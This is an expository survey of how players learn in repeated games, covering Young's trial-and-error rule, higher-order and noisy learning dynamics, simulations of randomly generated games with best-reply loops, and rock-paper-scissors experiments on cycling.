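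Learning this way is slow. In matching pennies, if players choose probabilities in multiples of 0.1, only one of the 121 possible pairs of mixed strategies is the equilibrium. Players must also test each mixed strategy for long enough to tell regret from bad luck. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the estimated regret at equilibrium still has a standard error of about 0.07 after 100 rounds.

A much simpler payoff-only rule is enough in weakly acyclic games, where players can reach a pure equilibrium from any combination of actions through some sequence of best responses, one player at a time. Potential games are a special case. Jason Marden and colleagues proved in 2007 that players will be at equilibrium most of the time if each occasionally tries another action and keeps it only if it gives a higher payoff. In other games this rule can fail, because players do not experiment more when someone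 else's change of action lowers their payoff.

### Four moods

Young (2008), in *Learning by Trial and Error*, added a reaction to such changes. In his learning rule, called interactive trial-and-error learning, each player remembers a benchmark action and a benchmark payoff, roughly what the player expects to earn. Each player is also in one of four moods. A content player usually repeats the benchmark action but experiments with a small probability r. Watchful and hopeful players always repeat the benchmark action to see whether a recent change in payoff lasts. A discontent player picks actions at random.

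The complete rule has thirteen transitions:

| mood | action | payoff, compared with benchmark | next mood | benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **content** | experiment | not higher | content | unchanged |
| **content** | experiment | higher | content | new action and payoff |
| **content** | benchmark | lower | watchful | unchanged |
| **content** | benchmark | equal | content | unchanged |
| **content** | benchmark | higher | hopeful | unchanged |
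| **watchful** | benchmark | lower | discontent | unchanged |
| **watchful** | benchmark | equal | content | unchanged |
| **watchful** | benchmark | higher | hopeful | unchanged |
| **hopeful** | benchmark | lower | watchful | unchanged |
| **hopeful** | benchmark | equal | content | unchanged |
| **hopeful** | benchmark | higher | content | same action, new payoff |
| **discontent** | random | any, with probability φ | content | new action and payoff |
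| **discontent** | random | any, with probability 1 − φ | discontent | unchanged |

The probability φ of calming down may depend on the current payoff and the benchmark. It would be natural for φ to be higher after a good payoff, but the proof requires only that φ is never too close to 0 or 1. Discontent players therefore sometimes settle for a poor payoff or keep searching after a good one.

Young proved that in any interdependent game with a pure Nash equilibrium, players who follow the rule and experiment rarely enough will play a pure equilibrium at least 1 − ε of the time, for any small ε. A game is interdependent if, whatever everyone is currently doing, any group that leaves out at least one player can change the payoff of someone outside it by changing its own actions. Any game without ties in its payoffs is interdependent. With only two players, the result holds without interdependence.

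### The rule in a hawk-dove game

Suppose Ann and Ben play hawk-dove, with the same payoffs as before. Both are content with dove and expect 1.

1. Ann experiments with hawk and gets 2. She adopts hawk as her benchmark action and now expects 2. Ben gets 0 instead of 1 and becomes watchful.
2. Both repeat their benchmark actions. Ben gets 0 again and becomes discontent.
3. Ben now picks at random. If he picks dove, he gets 0 and calms down with probability φ. He then expects 0 from dove, Ann expects 2 from hawk, and both are content at a pure equilibrium.
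4. If Ben picks hawk instead, both get −0.5 and Ann becomes watchful. If he picks it again in the next round, she becomes discontent too, and both search at random.

Only one experiment was needed to leave the starting point. One is also enough if both players settle on hawk, since either can then raise their payoff from −0.5 to 0 by trying dove.

At the equilibrium, a single experiment changes nothing for long. If Ben tries hawk, he gets −0.5 and rejects it. Ann also gets −0.5 and becomes watchful, but in the next round Ben is back to dove, so she gets her usual 2 and is content again. If Ann tries dove, she gets 1 and rejects it, while Ben becomes hopeful for a round. They leave the equilibrium only if two experiments coincide or follow one another:

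- If both experiment at once, Ben gets 2 from hawk and adopts it.
- If Ben tries hawk twice in a row, Ann becomes discontent.
- If Ann tries dove twice in a row, Ben comes to expect 1. When she returns to hawk, he is disappointed and becomes discontent.

Each of these has a probability of about r² per round. If r is 1%, Ann and Ben leave the dove pair after about 50 rounds on average but stay at an equilibrium for about 3,300. Halving r doubles the first figure and quadruples the second, so the share of time spent at equilibrium approaches 100% as experiments become rarer.

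The general proof also has to show that players can reach an equilibrium from any starting point without two experiments happening at once. If one experiment makes a player discontent, interdependence means that player's random choices can disturb another player, and the two of them can disturb a third. Eventually everyone may be discontent, and their random choices then have some chance of landing on an equilibrium, where they become content again.

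Young gives a three-player game in which trial-and-error learning can fail to reach a pure equilibrium, although one exists. The third player's payoff never varies, so that player stays content with their initial action. One of the third player's actions leaves the other two in a game without a pure equilibrium. If the third player starts with that action, the other two keep changing their choices indefinitely.

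### What the guarantee means

Under Young's rule, players are at an equilibrium in most rounds. The theorem describes play round by round, unlike results about average play, such as those for fictitious play in matching pennies.

However, the players leave every equilibrium sooner or later, and the guarantee does not apply to any particular round. Experiments also limit the share of time spent at equilibrium. If two players each experiment 1% of the time, at least one of them is experimenting in about 2% of rounds, so ε has to be larger than r.

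The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium players will reach. In a two-player stag hunt, it takes two experiments to leave either the stag pair or the hare pair, so both remain likely in the long run. Players may also take a very long time to find an equilibrium. If ten discontent players have two choices each and φ is one half, the chance that they all pick a given equilibrium and calm down there in the same round is about one in a million. The players have less information than under Hart and Mas-Colell's rule and face the same problem of scale.

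The theorem does not cover games with only mixed equilibria, such as rock-paper-scissors. Players who randomise get payoffs that vary from round to round, so they would keep changing mood for no good reason. They could average their payoffs over many rounds and ignore small changes, but Young explains that the proof does not carry over easily, because mixed strategies can make a player's payoff the same whatever the opponent does. Commuters whose travel times depend on the weather have a similar problem, even in a game with a pure equilibrium. Young did not present the rule as a description of how people behave, but experimenters have since looked for these search patterns in players who see only their own payoffs.

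### Players who forecast payoffs

Hart and Mas-Colell's 2003 theorem assumes that players track only their current mixes. Under what control theorists call higher-order dynamics, players also remember other quantities, such as a running estimate of how payoffs are changing. Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, show that this extra memory can overcome the obstacle without chance or knowledge of others' payoffs.

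In Jordan's game, suppose players shift probability towards the action with the higher payoff, in proportion to its advantage. Small deviations from the mixed equilibrium then rotate and grow at a rate of 0.5, because each player responds to a neighbour's current strategy, which is already changing. If players instead respond to accurate forecasts of their payoffs one unit of time ahead, the growth rate becomes −0.5 and the deviations die out.

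Whether the forecasts stabilise the equilibrium depends on the size of the payoffs. They fail if one player's payoffs are multiplied or divided by 10, although this changes nobody's best responses. Toonsi and Shamma prove a general version of this result for a broad family of such rules. For every equilibrium that uses all strategies and has no other equilibria arbitrarily close to it, some rule in the family converges to it from nearby starting points, but each rule fails to stabilise the equilibrium in some rescaled version of Jordan's game.

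*Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2026) extends the positive result to a higher-order replicator dynamic and to players who see only their own realised payoffs. It also constructs two games for which no rule can learn the mixed equilibrium of both. A lack of information about others' payoffs therefore does not prevent convergence in a given game, but no single rule works for all games, and the proofs do not explain how players would discover the right rule for theirs.

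To settle at the mixed equilibrium of a two-player coordination game, players would need a learning rule that is itself unstable. Such a rule can fail to find the best action even when payoffs never change, so sensible people would not use it. This is a reason to expect people to leave that equilibrium, even if they are good at forecasting.

### When the noisier learner earns more

In all these models, players choose better when they respond more precisely to payoffs. But Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026) show in *Evolution of noisy learning in games* that a noisy learner can beat a precise one when a game has two equilibria that favour different players.

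They use a snowdrift game, which has the same structure as hawk-dove. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each would like the other to clear it. If both cooperate by clearing the snow, each gets 1. If only one does, the cooperator gets 0.1 and the other driver gets 1.5. If neither does, both get 0. In each of the two pure equilibria, one driver cooperates and the other defects.

In each round, one player, picked at random, compares their current payoff with what the other action would have earned against the same choice by the partner. The player switches with probability 1/(1 + e^(−λd)), where d is the gain from switching and λ is the player's precision. Two players with precision 16 are at one of the two equilibria in 91% of rounds, and two with precision 2 in 63%. The average payoffs, which follow from the switching rule, are:

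| own precision | partner's precision 2 | partner's precision 16 |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| **16** | 0.63 | 0.73 |

When the two types meet, the noisy player earns 0.74 and the precise player earns 0.63. The noisy player gets 1.5 in 42% of rounds, compared with 35% for the precise player.

This happens because the noisy player is more likely to leave a bad equilibrium. When the noisy player, who has precision 2, is the lone cooperator, switching to defection lowers their payoff by only 0.1, and they do it 45% of the time when they can revise. Both players then get 0. If the precise player revises next, they switch to cooperation 83% of the time, because that raises their payoff by 0.1. That switch gives the noisy player the better equilibrium. When the precise player is the lone cooperator, they defect only 17% of the time, so they seldom give their partner the same reason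 to start cooperating.

Noise can also make a player leave a favourable equilibrium, but leaving lowers the player's payoff by 0.5, so even the noisy player does it only 27% of the time. The noisy player therefore errs more often when the loss is small and the error is likely to help. Noise works much like stubbornness in bargaining, except that the noisy player has no plan and fails to respond to small losses.

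The table also shows that it is slightly better to be noisy against a precise partner and precise against a noisy one. Couto and colleagues let precision evolve, with players who earn more leaving more offspring. In this snowdrift game, precision rises from zero and settles at about 5.6, after which neither noisier nor more precise newcomers can spread. In most prisoner's dilemmas, where defection is best whatever the partner does, precision keeps rising. In one stag hunt, the population splits into a group that chooses almost at random and another that nearly always gives the best response.

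The result appears under several learning rules. Couto and colleagues tested four special cases of the EWA model, including reinforcement learning and a noisy form of fictitious play, and for each they found games in which precision settles at a finite level. The advantage depends on a precise partner who keeps giving way. Players in the model cannot recognise a noisy partner and hold out against them, as people who meet repeatedly might. The evolutionary argument also assumes that precision is inherited and stays the same whatever the partner does, although people may well pay closer attention when more is at stake.

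## Simulations of randomly generated games

The convergence theorems cover games with a special structure, and the examples of cycling are special cases too. Neither shows whether convergence or cycling is more common, so researchers also study games drawn at random.

### How the simulations work

A simulation of two players with n actions each usually has four steps:

1. For each of the n² pairs of actions, draw one payoff for each player from a normal distribution.
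2. Give the two payoffs in each pair a chosen correlation, Γ. With Γ = −1 the game is zero-sum, with Γ = 0 the players' payoffs are unrelated, and with Γ = 1 they are identical.
3. Keep the payoffs fixed, start both players with random choice probabilities and run the learning rule.
4. Classify the path.

The last step, classifying each path, requires rules of thumb. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, checked each path after every 10,000 steps. They recorded a fixed point if no probability had varied by more than 1%, and a limit cycle if all probabilities kept returning to within 0.1% of their earlier values at regular intervals. If neither had happened after 500,000 steps, they called the path chaotic. Some paths look chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settle, so this method can overstate how common chaos is.

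### Two actions each

In a two-by-two game, each player compares two payoffs for each of the opponent's actions. That makes four comparisons and 16 possible patterns. Pangallo and colleagues sort the patterns into three classes. The last three columns give each class's share of random games:

| class | pure equilibria | example | Γ = −1 | Γ = 0 | Γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **dominance-solvable** | one | prisoner's dilemma | 2/3 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
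| **coordination** | two | stag hunt, hawk-dove | 0 | 1/8 | 1/3 |
| **discoordination** | none | matching pennies | 1/3 | 1/8 | 0 |

Pangallo and colleagues then worked out how players behave in each class of game if they learn by a version of the EWA model. Their behavior depends on memory loss, α, and precision, λ. Players who forget quickly or respond weakly settle near an even mix in any game. For example, if one action always pays 1 more than the other and attractions are running totals, the log odds of choosing the better action settle at λ/α. A player chooses it only 55% of the time when λ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, but more than 99.9% of the time when λ = 1 and α = 0.1.

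Players who respond more strongly settle close to a pure equilibrium if the game has one, and in a coordination game their starting point determines which one they reach. In discoordination games they may keep cycling, or even behave chaotically. In matching pennies with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, each round multiplies small deviations from the even mix by the square root of (1 − α)² + λ². Players who forget 10% per round therefore settle if λ is below 0.44 and cycle above that. At λ = 1 they cycle, but they would settle if they learned in steps a tenth as large, with α = 0.01 and λ = 0.1. Cycles in these small games therefore depend on people adjusting quickly. Experimenters can look for cycles by testing whether a player's successive choices are related, since they would be independent at a mixed equilibrium.

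### Fifty actions each

Galla and Farmer (2013), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, studied the same kind of learning in much larger games. Their simulated players had 50 actions each and took account of what every action would have earned. Between updates, each player observed the opponent's exact choice probabilities, as if they had played many rounds. Galla and Farmer found three regions:

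| payoffs | much forgetting relative to precision | little forgetting relative to precision |
|---|---|---|
| **negatively correlated** | a single fixed point | chaos, with some limit cycles |
| **positively correlated** | a single fixed point | one of many fixed points, depending on the start |

The chaotic region is widest when the players' payoffs are nearly unrelated and narrows towards Γ = −1. In zero-sum games, two players who learn in small steps settle at a fixed point if they forget at all. As they forget less, this point can move closer to equilibrium but take longer to reach.

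For unrelated payoffs, Sanders and colleagues calculated exactly where the first region ends in very large games. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, players settle when α is above about 1.65λ/√n, which is 0.23λ for 50 actions. Forgetting stabilises play in this region by keeping players from learning much, so settling does not mean they have reached a Nash equilibrium. The same calculation implies that even at the region's edge, players use all 50 actions, nine in ten of them with probabilities between about 0.2% and 6%.

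In the chaotic region, a player can choose an action often for a while and then almost never. Galla and Farmer saw probabilities as low as 10⁻⁷². Payoffs change little for long periods and then fluctuate sharply, as prices do in financial markets. This resemblance is weak evidence about markets, because many other processes produce similar bursts. The most complex chaos occurred at a correlation of about −0.6, and Galla and Farmer did not understand why.

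An opponent who kept records could exploit a simple cycle, but would need an impractical amount of data to predict such complex play. Galla and Farmer therefore conjectured that some games are unlearnable, meaning that every learning rule leads to chaos. The conjecture can hold only over practical lengths of time, because regret testing eventually brings two players close to equilibrium in any finite game.

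Galla and Farmer also suggest that real people may learn in or near the chaotic region. Statistical fits to laboratory data give a ratio of α to λ of roughly 0.03, though it varies widely between games. The comparison is shaky because the experiments used games with few actions and because the ratio, like precision, depends on the units of the payoffs.

Learning settles less easily when there are more players. Sanders and colleagues found that when payoffs are unrelated, the ratio of forgetting to precision needed for settling, adjusted for the size of the game, grows with the square root of the number of opponents each player has. It is therefore three times as high for ten players as for two. They relied on theory for this result because a game with ten players and ten actions each has 100 billion payoffs. Their simulations with five players had only four actions each.

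### Reading a loop off a payoff table

These simulations do not explain what it is about a game that prevents play from settling. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2019), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, looked for the answer in its best replies. Consider this game, with the row player's payoff first:

| | left | centre | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **top** | 5, 1 | 2, 6 | 0, 3 |
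| **middle** | 1, 6 | 4, 2 | 3, 5 |
| **bottom** | 3, 0 | 1, 2 | 6, 4 |

Suppose the players take turns, and each chooses the best reply to the other's last action:

1. If the row player chooses top, the column player compares 1, 6 and 3 and chooses centre.
2. Against centre, the row player compares 2, 4 and 1 and chooses middle.
3. Against middle, the column player compares 6, 2 and 5 and chooses left.
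4. Against left, the row player compares 5, 1 and 3 and returns to top.

This is a loop of four pairs of actions. Bottom and right are best replies to each other, so they form a pure equilibrium. Each player has two actions on the loop and one at the equilibrium, which gives a loop share of 2/(2 + 1), or two thirds. In larger games, some actions are not part of a loop or a pure equilibrium but lead to one or the other. Pangallo and colleagues proved that the loop share equals the probability that best replies from a random start end in a loop, averaged over all games with the same loops and pure equilibria.

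Players who remember more than the last action may leave the loop. Suppose the column player has seen top 40% of the time and middle 60%. Right would then earn 4.2 on average, left 4.0 and centre 3.6, although right is not the best reply to either top or middle. Choosing right makes bottom more attractive to the row player, and the two players can then reach the equilibrium.

To test whether the loop share still predicts anything for such players, Pangallo and colleagues generated 1,000 games with 20 actions each and unrelated payoffs. They ran six learning rules from 100 starting points in each game:

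- Bush–Mosteller reinforcement learning
- fictitious play
- the replicator dynamic for two populations
- EWA with exact knowledge of the opponent's probabilities
- EWA based on one observed action at a time
- EWA in which each player anticipates the opponent's next update

When games were grouped by their numbers of loops and equilibria, the loop share explained 78% of the variation across groups in how often fictitious play failed to settle, and 83% to 87% for the other rules. The loop share predicts much less well how often play fails to settle in a single game. In games with one pure equilibrium and no loop, play typically failed to settle in about 35% of runs. One reason is that players can get caught in a loop of replies that improve their payoffs but are not the best available.

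Runs were less likely to settle in competitive games, especially when players had more actions. When players' payoffs had a correlation of −0.7, about 70% of runs failed to settle with four actions, and nearly all failed with eight. With positively correlated payoffs, almost all runs settled regardless of the number of actions.

Fictitious play was an exception and often converged even in large competitive games, partly because Pangallo and colleagues measured its convergence differently. They tested whether the averages of past choices settled under fictitious play, but whether current probabilities settled under the other rules. The replicator dynamic would therefore count as not converging in a zero-sum game where only its time average settles.

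The failure rates also depend on how responsive the simulated players are. For EWA, Pangallo and colleagues used α = 0.18 and λ = √n so that players could get close to a Nash equilibrium. With these values, players forget far less, relative to their precision, than the calculation by Sanders and colleagues requires for unrelated payoffs. Less responsive players would have settled more often, but farther from equilibrium.

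### How many loops a random game has

Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, calculated how many loops to expect and how long they are. For unrelated payoffs, the average number of loops in which each player uses k actions follows from a short count:

1. Such a loop exists only if 2k particular actions are all best replies. Each is a best reply with probability 1/n, independently of the others, so the loop exists with probability 1/n²ᵏ.
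2. Each player's k actions can appear in n(n − 1)…(n − k + 1) orders. Multiplying the two players' numbers counts each loop k times, once for each place where it could start, so the number of possible loops is the square of this product divided by k.
3. Multiplying the two results gives an average of (1/k)(1 − 1/n)²(1 − 2/n)²…(1 − (k − 1)/n)².

For k = 1, where the "loop" is a pure equilibrium, the average number of loops per game is exactly one for any n. For k = 2 and n = 2, it is 1/8, which is the share of discoordination games in the earlier table. The average total number of loops with k ≥ 2 is 0.95 per game with 20 actions and about 2.8 with 1,000. This total grows like half the natural logarithm of n, while the length of the longest loop grows faster, in proportion to the square root of n.

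Karelas and colleagues also compared different kinds of game. Games in which both players always get the same payoff have no loops and about n/2 pure equilibria. Symmetric games, in which the players have the same options and payoffs, have about one and a half times as many loops and equilibria combined as games with unrelated payoffs.

Large random zero-sum games have about as many best-reply loops of any given length as random games with unrelated payoffs, but they almost never have a pure equilibrium. When each player has n actions, the probability of a pure equilibrium is (n!)²/(2n − 1)!, which is two thirds for two actions and about one in 9,000 for ten. Competition therefore makes best replies cycle mainly by removing the equilibria where players could stop, rather than by adding many more loops.

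### Taking turns and moving at random

When two players take turns, they cannot leave a loop of best replies, because at each step only one of them can gain by changing strategy. With more players, several may want to change at once, and the order in which they move can determine whether they leave the loop. Heinrich, Jang and Mungo (2023), in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, found that the order of moves is essentially irrelevant in potential games but matters in games in general. In large games, players who move in a fixed rotation rarely reach a pure equilibrium, even when one exists.

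Wiese and Heinrich (2021), in *The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics*, showed that the share of games in which successive best replies converge goes to zero as players or actions are added. But Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2023), in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, proved that in almost every game with many players, no ties and a pure equilibrium, some sequence of best replies leads to that equilibrium from any other combination of actions. In such games, simple rules that need no knowledge of others' payoffs reach a pure equilibrium with probability one. Both results can hold because players who move in a fixed order may miss a path that they would find if the order were random. As with the random search rules in the last section, players are not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium quickly.

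### Are real games like random ones?

The main objection to all these counts is that people do not play games drawn at random. If the actions are prices, neighbouring prices usually earn similar profits, but when payoffs are drawn independently, those profits are no more alike than the profits from distant prices. People also design many of the games they play, such as auctions, and may choose rules that help play settle. Galla and Farmer reply, correctly, that any two-player game could be drawn, but the games people play may be very unlikely draws, so the share of random games that cycle is not an estimate of the share of real games that do.

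Pangallo and colleagues defend the method by comparing it with work in ecology. In the 1970s, Robert May showed that larger randomly generated ecosystems are less stable. But many large real ecosystems have lasted a long time, so ecologists began to look for what makes them different from random ones. One later study found such a difference in how real food webs are organised. The comparison is less helpful for games, because nobody knows in advance that real games are stable. Market prices, for example, may fluctuate because traders keep responding to one another or because of outside news.

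In the simulations, only 2.7% of random games have no loop of best replies when each player has ten actions and the correlation between the players' payoffs is −0.7. Potential, supermodular and dominance-solvable games all belong to this small group. An economist who assumes that play settles in a large, competitive game therefore needs a reason to think that the game has a similar structure.

Being close to one of these classes may not be enough to avoid loops. Pangallo and colleagues generated games between random games and exact potential games. At 80% of the way to a potential game, the average loop share was 5% with three actions per player but 35% with 50. If a real game's payoffs are known, its loops can be read directly from the payoff table, without guessing how typical the game is.

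## Laboratory tests in rock-paper-scissors games

Rock-paper-scissors has become the standard laboratory test of whether people's play settles or cycles. Experimenters can vary the payoffs for a win, a tie or a loss to create two versions of the game with the same Nash equilibrium. The learning equations predict that play will settle in one version and cycle in the other. If people play differently in the two versions, the equilibrium alone cannot explain the difference.

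### A game in continuous time

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, compared two such games. In this table of payoffs to the row player, the first number belongs to the stable game and the second to the unstable one:

| | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **rock** | 36 / 60 | 24 / 0 | 66 / 66 |
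| **paper** | 96 / 72 | 36 / 60 | 30 / 30 |
| **scissors** | 24 / 0 | 96 / 72 | 36 / 60 |

Both games have a single equilibrium, with 25% rock, 25% paper and 50% scissors, where everyone averages 48 points. In the stable game a tie earns 36 points, a win earns 30 or 60 more than a tie, and a loss earns 6 or 12 less. In the unstable game a tie earns 60 points, a win earns 6 or 12 more, and a loss earns 30 or 60 less. Under the best-response dynamic, a population should settle at the equilibrium in the stable game and approach a limit cycle, the Shapley triangle, in the unstable one. Cason and colleagues also used a mirror image of the unstable game, with rock and paper exchanged, in which the cycle should run in the opposite direction.

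They held 11 sessions at two American universities, each with eight students who played 25 periods of 180 seconds for money. The screen called the strategies A, B and C, so habits from the children's game were of no use. Players could usually choose a mixture of strategies as well as a pure one, and earned its payoff against the average of the other players' choices. A coloured triangle, the "heat map", showed what every possible mixture would earn against the others' latest choices, so nobody had to calculate anything. Players adjusted in one of four ways:

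- **Continuous, slow.** Players clicked on a target, and their mixture moved towards it at a fixed speed, taking 10 seconds to get from one pure strategy to another.
- **Continuous, instant.** The mixture jumped to the target at once.
- **Discrete, mixed.** Each period had 20 rounds of 9 seconds, and all choices took effect together at the end of a round.
- **Discrete, pure.** The rounds were the same, but players had to choose a single strategy.

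### Counting cycles

A group's path is often too irregular to judge by eye, so Cason and colleagues set up a tripwire. They drew a line from the equilibrium to the edge of the triangle of population states, along which 25% of play is rock and less than 25% is paper. A group that cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock crosses this line once per lap, always in the same direction. Let F be the number of crossings in that direction during a period and B the number in the opposite direction. The cycle rotation index is then:

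- (F − B) / (F + B)

The index is 1 if every crossing is forward, −1 if every crossing is backward, and near 0 if the group has no consistent direction. With nine crossings forward and one backward, it is 0.8. The index does not measure the size of the cycles, so Cason and colleagues used the average squared distance between the group's mix and the equilibrium, which would be 0.187 on the Shapley triangle.

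| game | adjustment | F | B | index | squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **stable** | continuous, slow | 9.3 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.014 |
| **stable** | continuous, instant | 24.1 | 5.8 | 0.64 | 0.039 |
| **stable** | discrete, mixed | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.30 | 0.048 |
| **stable** | discrete, pure | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.04 | 0.093 |
| **unstable** | continuous, slow | 8.3 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.044 |
| **unstable** | continuous, instant | 30.3 | 1.9 | 0.89 | 0.112 |
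| **unstable** | discrete, mixed | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.089 |
| **unstable** | discrete, pure | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.129 |
| **mirror image** | continuous, slow | 0.3 | 8.5 | −0.94 | 0.048 |

The crossings and the index are both averages per period. Under all four kinds of adjustment, groups in the unstable game cycled in the predicted direction and stayed farther from equilibrium than groups in the stable game. In the mirror image of the unstable game, they cycled the other way. Their cycles were always smaller than the Shapley triangle.

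Some of the distance from equilibrium in the discrete, pure condition is due to chance. If eight people independently choose single strategies with the equilibrium probabilities, their average squared distance from equilibrium is 0.078. The observed distance was only slightly higher in the stable game, at 0.093, but the 0.129 in the unstable game is harder to attribute to chance.

### Average play

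The theory also predicts that average play in the unstable game should lie at the time average of the Shapley polygon (TASP), which is 24% rock, 31% paper and 45% scissors, with an average payoff of 51.1. In four of the five conditions with an unstable game, average play was closer to this point than to the Nash equilibrium. In the mirror image, for instance, the TASP is 31% rock, 24% paper and 45% scissors, and players averaged 30%, 24% and 46%. Statistical tests rejected the Nash equilibrium in all five conditions and the TASP in two.

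Payoffs point the same way. Players in the unstable games averaged between 48.8 and 50.7, always more than the equilibrium payoff of 48 and always less than 51.1. These averages are nearer the TASP payoff in three of the five conditions. (The article's text gives four, but its table shows three.)

The exception among the strategy averages is awkward for the theory because it comes from the slow condition, which fits the theory's assumptions best. In that condition, players of the unstable game averaged 23% rock, 28% paper and 49% scissors, which is closer to the Nash equilibrium. These averages are closer still to the rest point of logit choice with a precision of 0.2, which is about 22% rock, 28% paper and 50% scissors.

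Noisy choice can also push averages towards the TASP in a game that has no Shapley triangle. In the stable game with discrete, pure choices, players averaged 25% rock, 32% paper and 43% scissors, almost exactly the TASP of the unstable game. Logit choice shifts the stable game's resting point in the same direction, to 24%, 28% and 47% at a precision of 0.2. A surplus of paper is therefore weak evidence of a Shapley triangle, and the direction and size of the cycles are better evidence for the theory than the averages.

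### Cycles that should have died out

Cason and colleagues did not expect cycles to persist in the stable game. The cycles usually shrank over the five periods each group played, but even in later periods, groups with continuous adjustment stayed about 0.10 from equilibrium and kept cycling in the same direction.

Noise explains a different mismatch between theory and data, the small size of the cycles in the unstable game. Under the logit dynamic, that game has a limit cycle only when precision exceeds about 0.18 per point, and the cycle is still small just above this threshold. At the threshold, people choose a strategy about six times as often as one that pays 10 points less. The stable game has no such limit cycle at any precision.

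Large steps could explain persistent cycles in both games. If a fraction γ of the players revise in each round, and each moves a fraction θ of the way towards a noisy best response, the population moves γθ of the way. In the stable game, the population settles only if γθ is below about 0.3 when precision is 0.2, and below about 0.1 when precision is 0.5. Everyone can move at once in discrete rounds, so steps are probably large, while slow adjustment keeps them small. As this explanation implies, distance from equilibrium in the stable game rises steadily from the slow condition to the discrete, pure one. In the unstable game, however, the two middle conditions are not in the predicted order. Cason and colleagues also worked out this part of the theory after they saw the data.

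Step size is least convincing as an explanation for the slow condition, where the software prevented sudden moves and the rotation index was still 0.86. Chance may be enough to explain the rotation there. A group of eight people never stays exactly at equilibrium, because somebody is always trying something else, and a disturbed population follows a curved path back. With a precision of 0.2, it turns through about 80 degrees while its distance from equilibrium falls by a factor of 2.7. If new disturbances keep arriving, the group will rotate indefinitely in the predicted direction, on small and irregular loops, even though its equilibrium is stable. A high rotation index therefore does not prove that an equilibrium is unstable. The size of the cycles is a better guide, and it differed between the two games as predicted.

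### Changing the prize for winning

Moshe Hoffman and colleagues found the same difference in an experiment published in 2015, which used discrete rounds and no heat map. A loss paid 0, a tie paid 1 and a win paid 1.1, 2 or 4. In all three versions, the equilibrium is to play each strategy one third of the time. This equilibrium is unstable when a win pays 1.1, borderline when a win pays 2, as in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, and an ESS when a win pays 4. Thirty groups of 12 students played 100 rounds each, and in every round each student's choice was scored against those of the other 11 in the group.

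They measured distance from equilibrium by the number of people who would have to switch to leave four on each strategy. If 12 people choose at random, this number averages 1.9, and a group's average over 100 rounds should lie between 1.7 and 2.1 in 95% of cases. Nine of the ten groups with the smallest prize were above that range. Of the 20 groups with larger prizes, 19 were inside it and one was below. The result was the same in the last 50 rounds alone, so the groups with the smallest prize were not just slow to settle.

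The groups with prizes of 2 and 4 were as close to equilibrium as random players would be, but that does not mean they played at random. In half of all the groups, players saw only their own payoff and the group average after each round. These players were 14 percentage points more likely to keep a strategy if it had just earned more than the average. As a result, rounds with many rock players tended to precede rounds with many paper players, even with the larger prizes, a pattern that cannot be detected from each round's distance from the centre alone.

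### Why early experiments found no cycles

An early version of Hoffman's paper reported no cycles, and neither did a 2010 experiment in which Cason, Friedman and Hopkins added a fourth strategy, Dumb, that was never a best response. The TASP of their unstable game gives Dumb no weight. When payoffs were high, players chose Dumb less often in that game than in the stable one, but its share stayed well above zero. Players met in random pairs for 80 or more rounds. *A Simple Test of Learning Theory* used fixed pairs and found signs of cycling in both its stable and its unstable game, but two people who keep meeting may also be trying to outguess each other.

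Later work showed that cycles in discrete rounds are slow compared with the random variation around them. Xu, Zhou and Wang (2013), in *Cycle frequency in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors games*, had 12 groups of six students at Zhejiang University play 300 rounds of the ordinary game. A computer paired the players at random each round, and each player saw only their own result and their opponent's choice. Xu and colleagues counted net cycles by subtracting backward crossings of a tripwire from forward ones. The groups averaged 8.5 net cycles in 300 rounds, or 0.029 per round (about one every 35 rounds). Three of the 12 groups had more backward crossings than forward ones.

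After 100 rounds, the 12 groups had averaged only 1.1 net cycles, well within what chance could produce. Together, they showed a statistically significant direction only after about 150 rounds. The groups completed more cycles in the last 100 rounds than in the first 100, so the rotation did not fade.

These numbers help explain the weak results for discrete time in the experiment with the heat map. At 0.029 cycles per round, a period of 20 rounds contains about 0.6 of a cycle, too little to show in a single period. In the unstable game with discrete, pure choices, forward crossings exceeded backward ones by 0.7 per period, a similar speed. People therefore still cycle in discrete time, but they have fewer chances to respond, and because they all choose at once, random choices obscure the pattern.

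An opponent also has little to gain from cycles this slow. Xu and colleagues reproduced the speed with a logit rule in which players respond to the whole group's last choices with a precision of 0.20. Under that rule, even if all six players had just chosen rock, each would have only a 40% chance of choosing paper next. Someone who foresaw this and played scissors would earn about 7% more than by choosing at random, and such lopsided rounds almost never happen. The equilibrium approximates these players' earnings well, but not the order of their choices.

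The players could not have literally used the logit rule, because they never saw the whole group's choices. They must have responded to something in their own games.

### Responses to a win, a tie or a loss

Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, looked for the missing rule in 60 groups of six. A win was worth 1.1, 2, 4, 9 or 100 points, with 12 groups for each prize. The groups with a prize of 2 appear to be those of the 2013 study, measured in a new way, so they are not independent evidence. One group was unsuitable for the analysis because its members rarely changed their choices. Wang and colleagues added up the angles through which each group turned around the centre from one round to the next, instead of using a tripwire.

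For every prize, the average speed was between 0.018 and 0.031 cycles per round, and 48 of the 59 groups turned in the expected direction. Speed did not depend significantly on the prize. This is consistent with the larger distances that Hoffman found for the smallest prize, because a cycle's speed and size are different properties. Cason and colleagues also found that cycles in their stable and unstable games differed in size but not significantly in frequency.

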